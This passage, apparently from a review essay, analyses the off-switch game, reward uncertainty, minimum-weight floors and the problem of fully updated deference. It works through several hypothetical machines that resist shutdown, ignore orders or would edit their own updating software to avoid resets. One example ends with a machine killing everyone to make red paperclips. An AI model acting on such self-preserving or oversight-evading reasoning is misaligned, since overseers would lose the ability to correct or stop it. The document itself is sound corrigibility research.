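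A floor that keeps regret low can be much too small to keep a machine deferential. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, 20% of the person's answers were wrong. If the same is true of their orders to stop, a floor of 0.01 preserves deference only when the possible loss is more than about 25 times the gain, even though that floor was large enough for a quick recovery after a change of mind. The ten-expert example had a floor of 0.0004 for each expert. With a 5% error rate and a single rival at the floor, the loss must be more than about 130 times the gain to preserve deference. If all nine rivals are at the floor and all imply the same loss, their weights add up, and a loss about 15 times the gain is enough.

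The machine also stops deferring before the weight on B collapses. After five typical answers in the two-hypothesis example, B still has a weight of 1.5%, but deference requires 2.4% when the loss is ten times the gain, so the machine would act without waiting.

The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. The machine's best move depends on only five numbers: how likely the action is to be good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how likely the person is to decide correctly in each case. With two hypotheses, q in the numerator becomes the rate at which the person stops good actions, and q in the denominator the rate at which they allow bad ones.

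When the stakes are equal, a machine needs to give the rival hypothesis a weight of only about 2% to justify deferring to a person who wrongly stops 1% of good actions and misses half of the bad ones. If we swap those error rates, the required weight rises to about 34%. The machine therefore has more reason to wait for a supervisor who often overlooks problems but seldom raises a false alarm than for one who catches nearly every problem but also stops half of the good actions.

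### Learning from choices before deciding whether to defer

The off-switch game takes the machine's belief as given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, added the step in which the machine forms that belief. They model the interaction as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to the other player. Here the message is a set of the person's choices between pairs of options. The machine uses these choices to estimate how much the person values each option, then recommends a new option in place of the status quo. It can carry out the recommendation, do nothing or let the person decide.

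The person in this model has bounded rationality. Random noise affects each comparison, so they choose reliably between options of very different value and almost at random between options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never optimal if the machine is certain of their values. If the machine is uncertain, deferring is optimal in some cases but not others.

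They also considered a person who can't tell two options apart when the options' values differ by less than some threshold. The result here is weaker than their summary suggests. A machine with no uncertainty does worse by deferring when the options are too close for the person to distinguish. When they are further apart, the person chooses correctly and the machine loses nothing by deferring. But if communication carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

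In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave machines 30 noisy choices each and compared four ways of learning from them. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's values never deferred. The other three methods also represented uncertainty, with varying accuracy. All three led the machine to defer in some cases, and the differences between them were fairly small. The simulations use the theorem's assumptions, so they illustrate it more than they test it, but they suggest that even a rough representation of uncertainty is much better than none.

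A single best estimate is the most extreme form of collapse, because it gives every alternative zero weight. These results support keeping some weight on alternatives, but they don't show how much is enough or that a floor is the way to keep it. The machines that deferred had no floor and were uncertain because they had seen so few choices. For shutdown orders, Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine rank compliance above every other goal, instead of relying on uncertainty.

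### Where the argument stops

The case from deference depends on a very simple game. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave, examines three of its assumptions: that the players meet once, that the person is rational and that asking is free. ("Corrigibility" is the usual term for a machine's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

With more than one round, uncertainty can be a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and the machine has two actions. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine can infer that this action is bad, but it still doesn't know about the other. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience in this example by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut down means that neither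 action is worth taking. They also point out that the machine's disobedience is fairly mild, since it drops the rejected action and asks again.

If asking a question reduces the reward, it is worthwhile only when the rival hypothesis has enough weight, even if the person answering is infallible. In the calculation above with q = 0, if each question reduces the reward by c, waiting is better than acting only if the rival's weight e is greater than c/L. If that reduction is 1% of the loss from a bad action, the rival needs a weight of more than 1%. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so a sensible one will sometimes act without asking.

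Private information creates a problem that no weight on reward hypotheses can solve. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. New code on the old system crashes the computer, while old code on the new system fails harmlessly. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best achievable payoff averages 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average is 1.75. The best plan therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the user is rational and the assistant knows exactly what the user wants. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the user more information, or the assistant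 less, can make the assistant defer less often.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that machines that would each accept correction alone can fail to do so as a group once they respond strategically to one another.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their game. It is played once, and the person's use of the switch is the machine's only source of information about the reward. If the machine could learn about the reward another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide whether to act.

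## The case against: uncertainty should match the evidence

Advocates of calibrated updating argue that a tiny weight on a rival hypothesis is often correct, though supporters of a floor see it as a danger. A calibrated learner's weights match how often its hypotheses turn out to be true, so about one in a thousand of the hypotheses it weights at 0.001 are true. If the evidence against hypothesis B is overwhelming, a floor that lifts B to 0.01 makes the learner give B too much weight. If B's weight fell faster than the evidence justified, the learner's prior (its weights before any evidence) or its human model was wrong, and the designer should fix that rather than add a floor.

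### What extra uncertainty costs

Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot in their repeated game acts on the posterior mean, the average of the reward hypotheses weighted by Bayes' rule. No other weights lead to better actions on average. The proof assumes that the prior and the human model are correct.

The off-switch game illustrates the loss. Suppose the evidence leaves B, the hypothesis that the action is bad, with a weight of one in a million, but a floor raises it to 1%. A bad action would do 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, and the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. The machine will wait for permission, because 1% is well above the 0.05% at which waiting becomes better than acting. With accurate weights it would have acted, so waiting loses about 5% of the gain on every such decision.

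Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this trade-off for a designer who builds a machine without yet knowing who the customer will be. The designer knows from market research how much the action's value varies between customers, and each customer will give the machine a noisy estimate of that value. The designer can make the machine more deferential by programming it to treat the estimates as noisier than they are. The average payoff is highest when the machine's uncertainty equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Increasing the uncertainty further still strengthens the machine's incentive to wait, but lowers the average payoff.

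It falls more steeply when the machine can choose between four or eight actions instead of one. Suppose that the actions' values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that errors in the estimates also have standard deviation 1, and that the customer never wrongly allows or stops an action. With a single action, a machine that ignores the estimate and always asks earns 0.40 on average, the same as one that uses it, because the customer's veto already blocks every harmful action. With eight actions, a machine that proposes the most promising one earns about 1.05, while one that ignores the estimates still earns 0.40, because the customer can veto a poor proposal but can't replace it with a better one.

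Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists calibrated uncertainty among the conditions for deference in the off-switch game. So a Bayesian who thinks uncertainty should match the evidence can accept the whole argument from deference and still reject a minimum weight on alternative reward hypotheses.

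These results are stronger evidence against a large excess of uncertainty than against a small one. Near the top of a smooth peak, a small change in either direction loses very little, and a floor that moves 1% of the weight is a much milder change than telling the machine to distrust everything the customer reports. The peak's location also depends on the assumption that the designer in the model knows the true distributions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

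### Repairing the model instead

When the model is wrong, a common fix is to make each observation count for less. The learner raises the probability of each observation to a power w below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Jewson explains that researchers do this because ordinary posteriors can be overconfident when the model doesn't fit.

With the person who answers at random, plain updating typically moved the log-odds by about 14 over 100 answers, leaving the weaker hypothesis with a weight of about a millionth. With w = 0.1, the log-odds moved by 1.4, leaving it with a weight of 0.2. This is roughly the uncertainty a calibrated Bayesian wants, and it doesn't require a minimum weight.

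Discounting the evidence corrects overconfidence, but it doesn't help the learner adapt faster when a person changes their mind. The log-odds move a tenth as fast both before and after the change, so a learner that saw 100 answers before the change still needs about 100 more to return to even odds.

The right value of w is also hard to find. Jewson notes that a single w can't, in general, correct the uncertainty about every parameter. One way to choose w is to simulate data from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this method fails in Gaussian linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same result for every w. If it is unknown and the analyst uses a standard uninformative prior, the method's choice of w is fixed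 before any data are observed.

Other repairs deal with missing hypotheses. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot estimates both what a person wants and how well its hypotheses can explain the person's actions. In one demonstration, the person keeps a cup away from their body, a concern that none of the robot's hypotheses includes. The robot keeps its belief spread across all of them and assigns low confidence to the demonstration. This uncertainty comes from the poor fit, whereas a floor would have kept some weight on every hypothesis regardless of fit.

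Milli and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, the robot concludes that the model lacks something the person cares about, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

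They also found that if a robot ignores its prior and uses the hypothesis that best fits the person's orders, it takes the same actions even when it is wrong about how reliably the person gives good orders. The same error may change what the optimal Bayesian robot does. This is awkward for a strict Bayesian, because the method that is best when the model is right can be the more fragile one when the model is wrong.

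Sometimes the overconfidence comes from the training data. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that the standard method turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, which harms calibration. In log-odds, those preferences are 0.04 and 4.6, so the method discards a more than hundredfold difference. The paper proposes training with a score that preserves the person's stated confidence, such as the Brier score (the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome). A minimum weight added afterwards couldn't recover the lost information.

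### A floor is a forecast of change

None of these repairs helps a learner that models wishes as fixed. A calibrated Bayesian would let wishes change in the model, and the result is the fixed-share rule. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) describes this rule as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from round to round and each observation depends only on the current state.

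In reward learning, the unseen state is the hypothesis that currently describes the person. After each answer, it stays in force with probability 1 − α. With probability α, the model redraws it from all d hypotheses with equal chances, so the same one can come up again. A Bayesian learner that believes this does two things in each round:

1. It applies Bayes' rule to the answer.
2. It works out which hypothesis will be in force next. Hypothesis B will be in force if it was already and no redraw occurred, or if a redraw picked it. Its new weight is therefore (1 − α) × its weight after step 1, plus α/d.

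This is exactly fixed share under logarithmic loss. Setting α to 0 gives plain Bayesian updating, while setting it to 1 resets all the weights to equal after every round, so the learner never learns which hypothesis is best.

The floor α/d is thus the probability, in each round, that a given rival hypothesis takes over. With two hypotheses, a floor of 0.01 implies that the person's wishes change about once every 100 answers. With ten hypotheses, the same floor implies a change about every 11 answers, since each of the nine rivals has a 1% chance of taking over each time. A designer who copies a floor from a short list of hypotheses to a long one is therefore assuming that the person's wishes change much more often.

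(A floor maintained by projection doesn't correspond to any such model with fixed probabilities of change, because the amount of weight it moves depends on how far the weights have fallen.)

If the forecast is wrong and the wishes never change, sharing can make the learner's predictions worse. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives a bound which implies that, under logarithmic loss, sharing adds at most ln(1/(1 − α)) per round to the loss from plain updating. At α = 0.01, that is about 10 nats (units of logarithmic loss with natural logarithms) over 1,000 rounds, so the learner may give the person's whole run of choices a probability up to about 23,000 times smaller than it would have without sharing.

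The actual loss is lower, because a redraw can pick the same hypothesis again. With two hypotheses, half of the redraws do, which reduces the limit to about 5 nats. But a floor of 0.01 then requires an α of 0.02, which brings the limit back to about 10. At that setting, the model assigns a probability of only 1 in 23,000 to the person's wishes staying the same for 1,000 answers. Someone who thinks that preferences of this kind are stable has no Bayesian reason to accept that probability.

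The Bayesian can also be unsure about the rate of change. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions of fixed share in which the rate falls over time. If it falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far, the extra log loss in a stable world is at most about 7.9 nats after 1,000 rounds and 12.5 after 100,000. With a constant α of 0.01, the upper bound after 100,000 rounds would be about 1,005 nats. With a rate that falls somewhat faster than 1/t, the extra loss never exceeds 1 nat. But the minimum weight shrinks along with the rate, so the learner is slower to notice a change of mind that comes late.

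### Insurance against a wrong model

Koolen and de Rooij chose the prior in fixed share for its guarantees, not as a statement of belief. The slogan of their 2008 paper is "we do not understand the data". A designer can treat a floor the same way. A designer who doubts that wishes reverse every 100 answers may still suspect that the learner's model is wrong somewhere, and may accept a small steady loss to limit the damage.

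In the two-hypothesis example, a floor of 0.01 adds at most 2 nats of loss over 200 answers if the person's wishes stay the same. If their wishes reverse at answer 100, the floor reduces the loss by about 74 nats. It therefore lowers the expected loss if the chance of such a reversal is above roughly 3%.

A calibrated Bayesian designer who puts the chance of a reversal at 3% can give the learner a prior that is 97% plain updating and 3% fixed share. If nothing changes, this mixture adds at most 0.03 nats of loss, compared with 2 for fixed share alone. If the reversal happens, the mixture loses at most 3.5 nats more than fixed share alone, which is small next to the 82 that plain updating loses. A constant floor is worse than the mixture whenever stability is much more likely than change, so the case for a floor is strongest when the designer can't state a probability.

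Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown order should rest on weaker assumptions than a correct prior and a correct reward function, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. A minimum weight only partly achieves this, because it makes the learner less dependent on its prior but still leaves it relying on its list of hypotheses and its model of the human.

### A case in which the human model is to blame

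A minimum weight can do little when the learner misreads the person, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game shows. In the game, a person may be unable to stop a robot from completing the wrong shape. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The shape the person wants needs both new blocks at the side, while the rival shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts with weight b on the shape the person wants.

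The person's most telling move is to place a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people simply build, with no thought for what the robot will conclude. On that assumption, someone who wants the true shape always places the block at the side, and someone who wants the rival does so half the time, because either order works. After the move, Bayes' rule gives the true shape a weight of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

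This is the highest the result can be, because the calculation already treats the person as perfectly reliable. If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the rival shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, and the outcome would have been the same.

A floor of 0.01 helps very little, because the robot's probability for the true shape can still reach only 0.0198 after the person's move. To help the person, the floor would have to exceed 1/3, and the highest possible floor with two hypotheses is 1/2. A robot with a floor that high would hardly learn anything. If the game allowed more moves like this one, each would double the odds of the true shape, and a robot that started at 0.01 would need seven of them to favor it.

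The robot does far better if it reads the move as a deliberate message. It assumes the person can anticipate how a literal and slightly unreliable robot would respond. Someone who wanted the rival shape would place their block on top, because this rules out the true shape and makes the literal robot a little more likely to finish correctly. A block at the side must therefore mean that the person wants the true shape. If the person is perfectly reliable, the robot's weight on the true shape goes to 1 after this one move, however small b was.

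For a less reliable person, b still matters. Each correctly placed block earns one point, but when b is 0.01, a person who wants the rival shape gains only about 0.017 points by placing a block on top. The robot has to believe that people notice differences this small. The table below uses Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas to illustrate how large β, the measure of the person's reliability, has to be.

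| Starting weight of the true shape | Highest weight after the move, literal robot | β needed for a weight above 1/2 when the robot reads the move as a message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 270 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | about 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | about 1 |

A β of 1 describes a rather careless person, but no one is as precise as a β of 270 implies. The starting weight therefore still matters even with a better human model. A floor of 0.1 would be useless to the literal robot in this game, but it would let the other robot understand a much less precise partner.

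The result requires the person to choose their moves to inform the robot, reason correctly about how a literal robot would react, and know the robot's current weights. The shape they want must also be one the robot is considering. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others, because these are very unlikely under either hypothesis.

If people simply build, reading their moves as messages can be much worse than taking them literally. Suppose the robot's weight of 0.01 is accurate, so 99 people in 100 want the rival shape. Half of those 99 will happen to place their block at the side, and a robot that reads this as a message will confidently build the wrong shape. It fails about half the time, while the literal robot fails once in 100.

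Milli and Dragan (2019) proved a general version of this point in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In any game where a robot and a person share a payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't trying to teach does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is. The proof requires only that each robot responds optimally to the person it expects, and that the person's attempt to teach doesn't make things worse. They then tested both robots on data from 60 people who had moved through simple grid worlds, some knowing that a learner would watch them. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed no teaching inferred the reward at least as accurately as the robot that expected it.

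Milli and Dragan also complicate the advice to repair the human model. They showed that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse at inferring what they want, so a designer can't judge a repair only by whether it improves the model's predictions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot that looks for messages responds more to what people do, however accurate its human model, and so gives them more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, although someone who doesn't know that the robot is looking for messages may not know how to use that control.

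Their theorem covers what they call action-separable games, in which each goal has its own signalling moves. These moves are never the best signal for any other goal, and the person loses nothing by using them. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions before relying on the result. The game with the two shapes meets them, because a block at the side is a correct step towards the true shape and a block on top is a correct step towards the rival. The theorem doesn't apply to the many tasks in which a person has to interrupt useful work to send a clear signal, or in which the same move is the best signal for several goals.

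## The objection that a floor cannot secure deference

Supporters of a floor and advocates of calibrated updating disagree about how uncertain a machine should be, but both expect the right amount of uncertainty to give it a reason to accept correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that uncertainty can't reliably provide that reason. A machine can value what people tell it and still refuse to let them switch it off, because it can learn from them and then act on what it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

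### Learning first and acting later

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, illustrates the argument with a machine that has three equally likely hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine then rules out blue paperclips, leaving a weight of 0.5 on each of the other two hypotheses.

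Suppose that making the right product is worth 1 and making the wrong one is worth 0. The machine could then:

- pick one product and make only that, for an expected payoff of 0.5
- make half of each, for a certain payoff of 0.5
- accept shutdown and leave the work to people, who know what they want but achieve only a fraction h of what the machine could, for a payoff of h

The machine does best to accept shutdown if h is above 0.5. With these options, it should defer more when it is more uncertain, because the threshold falls to 1/n with n equally likely hypotheses. A machine with a thousand such hypotheses should accept shutdown even by people who would achieve only 1% as much.

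In Yudkowsky's objection, the machine can also stay on, find out what people want and then make it. If finding out reduces the payoff by c, this option is worth 1 − c, and the machine prefers it to shutdown whenever 1 − c is greater than h. With h = 0.6 and c = 0.05, shutdown (0.6) beats guessing (0.5), but learning first (0.95) beats both. The number of hypotheses now matters only if a longer list takes more effort to narrow down.

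The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. Deferring to people makes sense only if they know something about the right answer and act on it. But then the machine can learn the answer by watching them or asking them.
2. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, so it acts on its final estimate.
3. A machine that foresees this will resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain, because shutdown would prevent it from acting later with better information.

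The off-switch game leaves out the option of learning more before deciding, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. *The Veto Variable* points out that deference therefore depends on the machine's other sources of information as well as its uncertainty.

Resistance is most dangerous when the final estimate is wrong. In the essay's main example, the machine is certain that people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask a question but no reason to stop. It asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

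### Frozen weights and floors

A designer also can't secure deference by including some uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, so that the machine never finishes learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a standard result that if an agent can't learn more about its reward, replacing its distribution over rewards with its average doesn't change its behaviour.

Suppose a designer freezes the weights at 0.99 for hypothesis A and 0.01 for hypothesis B, and an action is worth +1 under A and −10 under B. The weighted average is 0.89, so the machine behaves as if it were certain that the action is worth 0.89. The frozen weight on B makes the machine more cautious, since it will reject any action whose loss under B is more than 99 times the gain under A. But an order to stop can't change the weights, so the machine learns nothing from it about whether the action is good.

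Such uncertainty can also arise without a designer adding it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a move that is optimal under both the true goal and a rival. The true goal allows k optimal moves, and the rival allows m, including those k. If the person is perfectly reliable and picks among optimal moves at random, seeing that move multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/k. When both goals allow exactly the same moves, this ratio is 1, and an observer can never tell from the person's moves which goal is true.

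An agent that has averaged out its uncertainty has a settled preference about being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a theorem by Elliott Thornley about such preferences. The theorem assumes that they are transitive, that they don't depend on which options are available, and that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

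A floor stops B's weight from falling below 0.01 but, unlike a frozen weight, lets evidence raise it. The machine therefore always has something left to learn, so the averaging result doesn't apply directly.

This helps people correct the machine while it is running, but it helps them much less to shut it down. A machine with a floor always has a reason to keep consulting people, and it can consult them only while it is switched on. In the calculation above, 1 − c can exceed h no matter how long the learning continues.

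### A machine that expects its own resets

A floor can also conflict with the machine's own planning. Fixed share is correct Bayesian updating for a learner that expects the person's wishes to change. If a designer adds the same rule to a machine whose planning assumes that wishes never change, the machine will treat each future increase in B's weight as an error.

Suppose strong evidence has just lowered B's weight to 0.0001, and the software will raise it back to 0.01 before the next decision. The next action gains 1 under A and loses 100 under B, and the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. With B at 0.01, the machine will wait for permission. But under its current weights, acting at once has an expected value of 0.990 and waiting only 0.949, so the reset lowers the expected value by about 0.04.

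If the machine expects 1,000 such decisions and no new evidence, the resets lose it about as much as 40 successful actions are worth. It then has an incentive to avoid them if doing so would lose it less than that. It could edit the updating software, pass its current weights to a program without a floor, or commit itself to a plan before the next reset.

Neth makes a related argument about learning in general. The theorem that free information never has a negative expected value assumes that an agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. If the agent gives any probability to updating in another way, in some situations it should refuse free information. Neth doesn't discuss floors, but the reasoning also applies to a machine that expects its software to change its beliefs for what it considers no good reason.

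One solution is to let the machine plan with the same model of change that justifies the floor, so that the resets are correct under its own model. But the machine must then also rely on that model's forecast of how fast wishes change, which advocates of calibrated updating think is often wrong.

Another approach is to build an agent that ignores its future resets. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that behave as if they will never be shut down or have their software changed. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, has this property because it values each action as if the agent would always act optimally afterwards. Such an agent has no incentive to protect its weights, although it may start projects that it will abandon after the next reset.

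### When the true reward is missing

A floor can't protect the true reward if that reward isn't among the hypotheses. The hypotheses of the robot arm described earlier all leave out distance from people. Each one gives that distance a score of zero, so any weighted average of them does too. A floor would preserve several wrong alternatives, and the robot would still have no reason to stay away from people.

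Milli and colleagues give an example in which the robot will never follow a certain order, whatever its weights. The robot scores each action by multiplying two features by numbers it has to learn, then adding the results. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third is best if the learned numbers have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The second never beats both of the others, so a robot that maximises its estimate won't choose it. If the second action means standing still, the person can't get the robot to stand still by ordering it to.

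*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation by Hadfield-Menell (2021), describes how a robot whose model omits something the person cares about goes on taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. Under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete account of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens when what the machine scores competes for resources with what it doesn't. For example, a household robot that scores cleanliness but not quiet would vacuum all night.

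Hadfield-Menell's theoretical remedies are to limit the machine's impact and to let people revise its incentives over time. A floor helps with revision only if the machine's set of reward hypotheses already includes the one needed.

A system might even delete the right hypothesis. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers systems that can modify their own hypotheses. Such a system could discard concepts like consent or harm because they seem redundant and dropping them improves a narrow measure of performance. Later corrections about consent would then look to the system like noise or isolated exceptions. The paper illustrates this with experiments but doesn't claim to have shown it in deployed systems. A floor on the weights wouldn't prevent the deletion unless the designer also stopped the system from removing hypotheses.

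### Dropping the assumptions of the off-switch game

Other researchers have tested the off-switch result by removing its assumptions. Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game is a small version of Yudkowsky's argument, because the machine ignores a shutdown order to learn whether its other action is any good.

Carey drops the assumption that the machine has the correct reward function. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine prefers the risky action under both hypotheses, so it takes that action whatever the person says. This happens even though both hypotheses start with a weight of 0.5, far above any floor discussed so far.

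The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the machine can gain in all the other cases combined. A shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty machine can choose to ignore it, but hard-coded obedience does, because the person can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine disobeys. The average payoff is then 0.9.

But if the machine can take a route that avoids the button, the average becomes negative again. Carey tried two repairs:

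- A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy machine shut down too, so it achieves nothing.
- Compensating the machine for what it would have earned by continuing works if the detour has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small gain.

Carey also found a case in which the safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed fails. Under that safeguard, a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model explains the orders. If the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions look perfect during the test, but afterwards it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

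Neth drops the assumption that the machine can read the person's preferences perfectly. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

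At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the hotel even after Alice said no. By Bayes' rule, it would then be 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. But it expects the booking to be worth 45 if she likes the hotel and only −5 if she doesn't, so the expected value of booking is still about +2.8. The assistant is willing to hear Alice's answer, but not to commit to following it. Neth concludes that designers still have to worry about the machine's prior, which reward uncertainty was supposed to make less important.

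Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. If the person knows everything relevant that the machine has observed, always waiting is still an optimal plan. Otherwise, as in their file-deletion game, the machine may do better by acting alone.

A variant of that game shows how giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less often. The assistant has code of type A or B, and the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, with all combinations equally likely:

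| Operating system | Payoff of running code A | Payoff of running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The user can then infer that a request means code B, and allow it on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3.

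Letting the assistant talk to the user doesn't always restore deference. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always waiting is again optimal. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more message to the set can make it wait less often.

Some of these cases are more troubling than others. In the operating-system game, the user is better off when the assistant acts alone, whereas Carey's faulty machine does great harm. A higher weight on the hypothesis that Alice dislikes the hotel would make Neth's assistant defer, but no weighting of the available hypotheses would fix Carey's machine.

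### How defenders of assistance games reply

Russell's main reply is that the machine in the paperclip story has an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours, and that nobody should build a machine like that. If a prior excludes the true reward but includes one that is only 0.1% different, a machine that optimises the included reward still gives people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Russell thinks this is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

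Russell also points out that staying switched on to observe is an action. Unless the machine is sure that observing is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission for that too. For example, a machine that blocks a railway line while it observes may be doing damage.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle far from human values. If somebody did find a rule that worked, people would never need to stop the resulting machine, but they still couldn't. The essay concludes that the dispute seems to depend on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

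Other defenders of assistance games have generalized Russell's reply. They argue that if the machine gives the true reward some weight and its beliefs are accurate, it will resist shutdown only when it has good reason to expect a better result by the person's own standards. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines two more basic problems. The prior may exclude the true reward, and competition may push developers to select machines more for effective action than for accurate beliefs.

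This diagnosis is fair, but accepting it means giving up much of what made reward uncertainty attractive. People want to be able to switch a machine off because they don't expect to get its prior right. If the machine reliably defers only when its prior is good enough, uncertainty can't replace a method of learning values that reaches the right answer given enough evidence. Sceptics of assistance games make the same point, so the two sides disagree less about the logic than about how hard such a method is to find.

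A more modest defence treats uncertainty as a stopgap. Russell reportedly accepts that inferring human values may be very hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science may be able to keep pace with AI. The best available account of what people want would then always be good enough for the machines in use. A floor works fairly well as a stopgap because it keeps existing hypotheses easy to revive while the machine still has much to learn and people can still add missing ones.

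### Making deference a separate objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design in which deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward. The machine has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. wait for the person's approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task

The first objective scores +1 if the machine waits, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The machine multiplies each of the five scores by a fixed number and adds the results. These multipliers are far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones.

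For example, suppose the multipliers are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the total by 14. In return, the machine could gain at most 8 from the third objective, 3 from the fourth and 2 from the fifth, which add up to 13, so it waits however sure it is that the action is good. Nayebi proves this result for a single round, regardless of what the machine and the person know or how often the person makes mistakes.

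The machine gives up some value in exchange. In the file-deletion game, for example, it would always wait and so get less value than the best plan would. This may seem wasteful to someone who trusts the machine's judgement but worthwhile to someone who worries about the kind of fault Carey describes.

Nayebi also has a theorem for many rounds that allows for errors in the learned objectives and in the machine's planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible total score and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth multiplier, and the required gaps make M more than 4.5 times that multiplier. The conditions can therefore all hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means the machine must give very little weight to future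 rewards. One factor in the bound on failures then exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so even tiny errors make the guarantee empty.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever violate these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Benavoli and colleagues make a similar proposal, which puts compliance with shutdown first and requires the machine's preferences about shutdown and its other preferences to be independent of each other. In both designs, reward hypotheses affect only how the machine does its task. A floor could still help the machine keep up with a person's changing wishes, but its willingness to stop would no longer depend on the floor.

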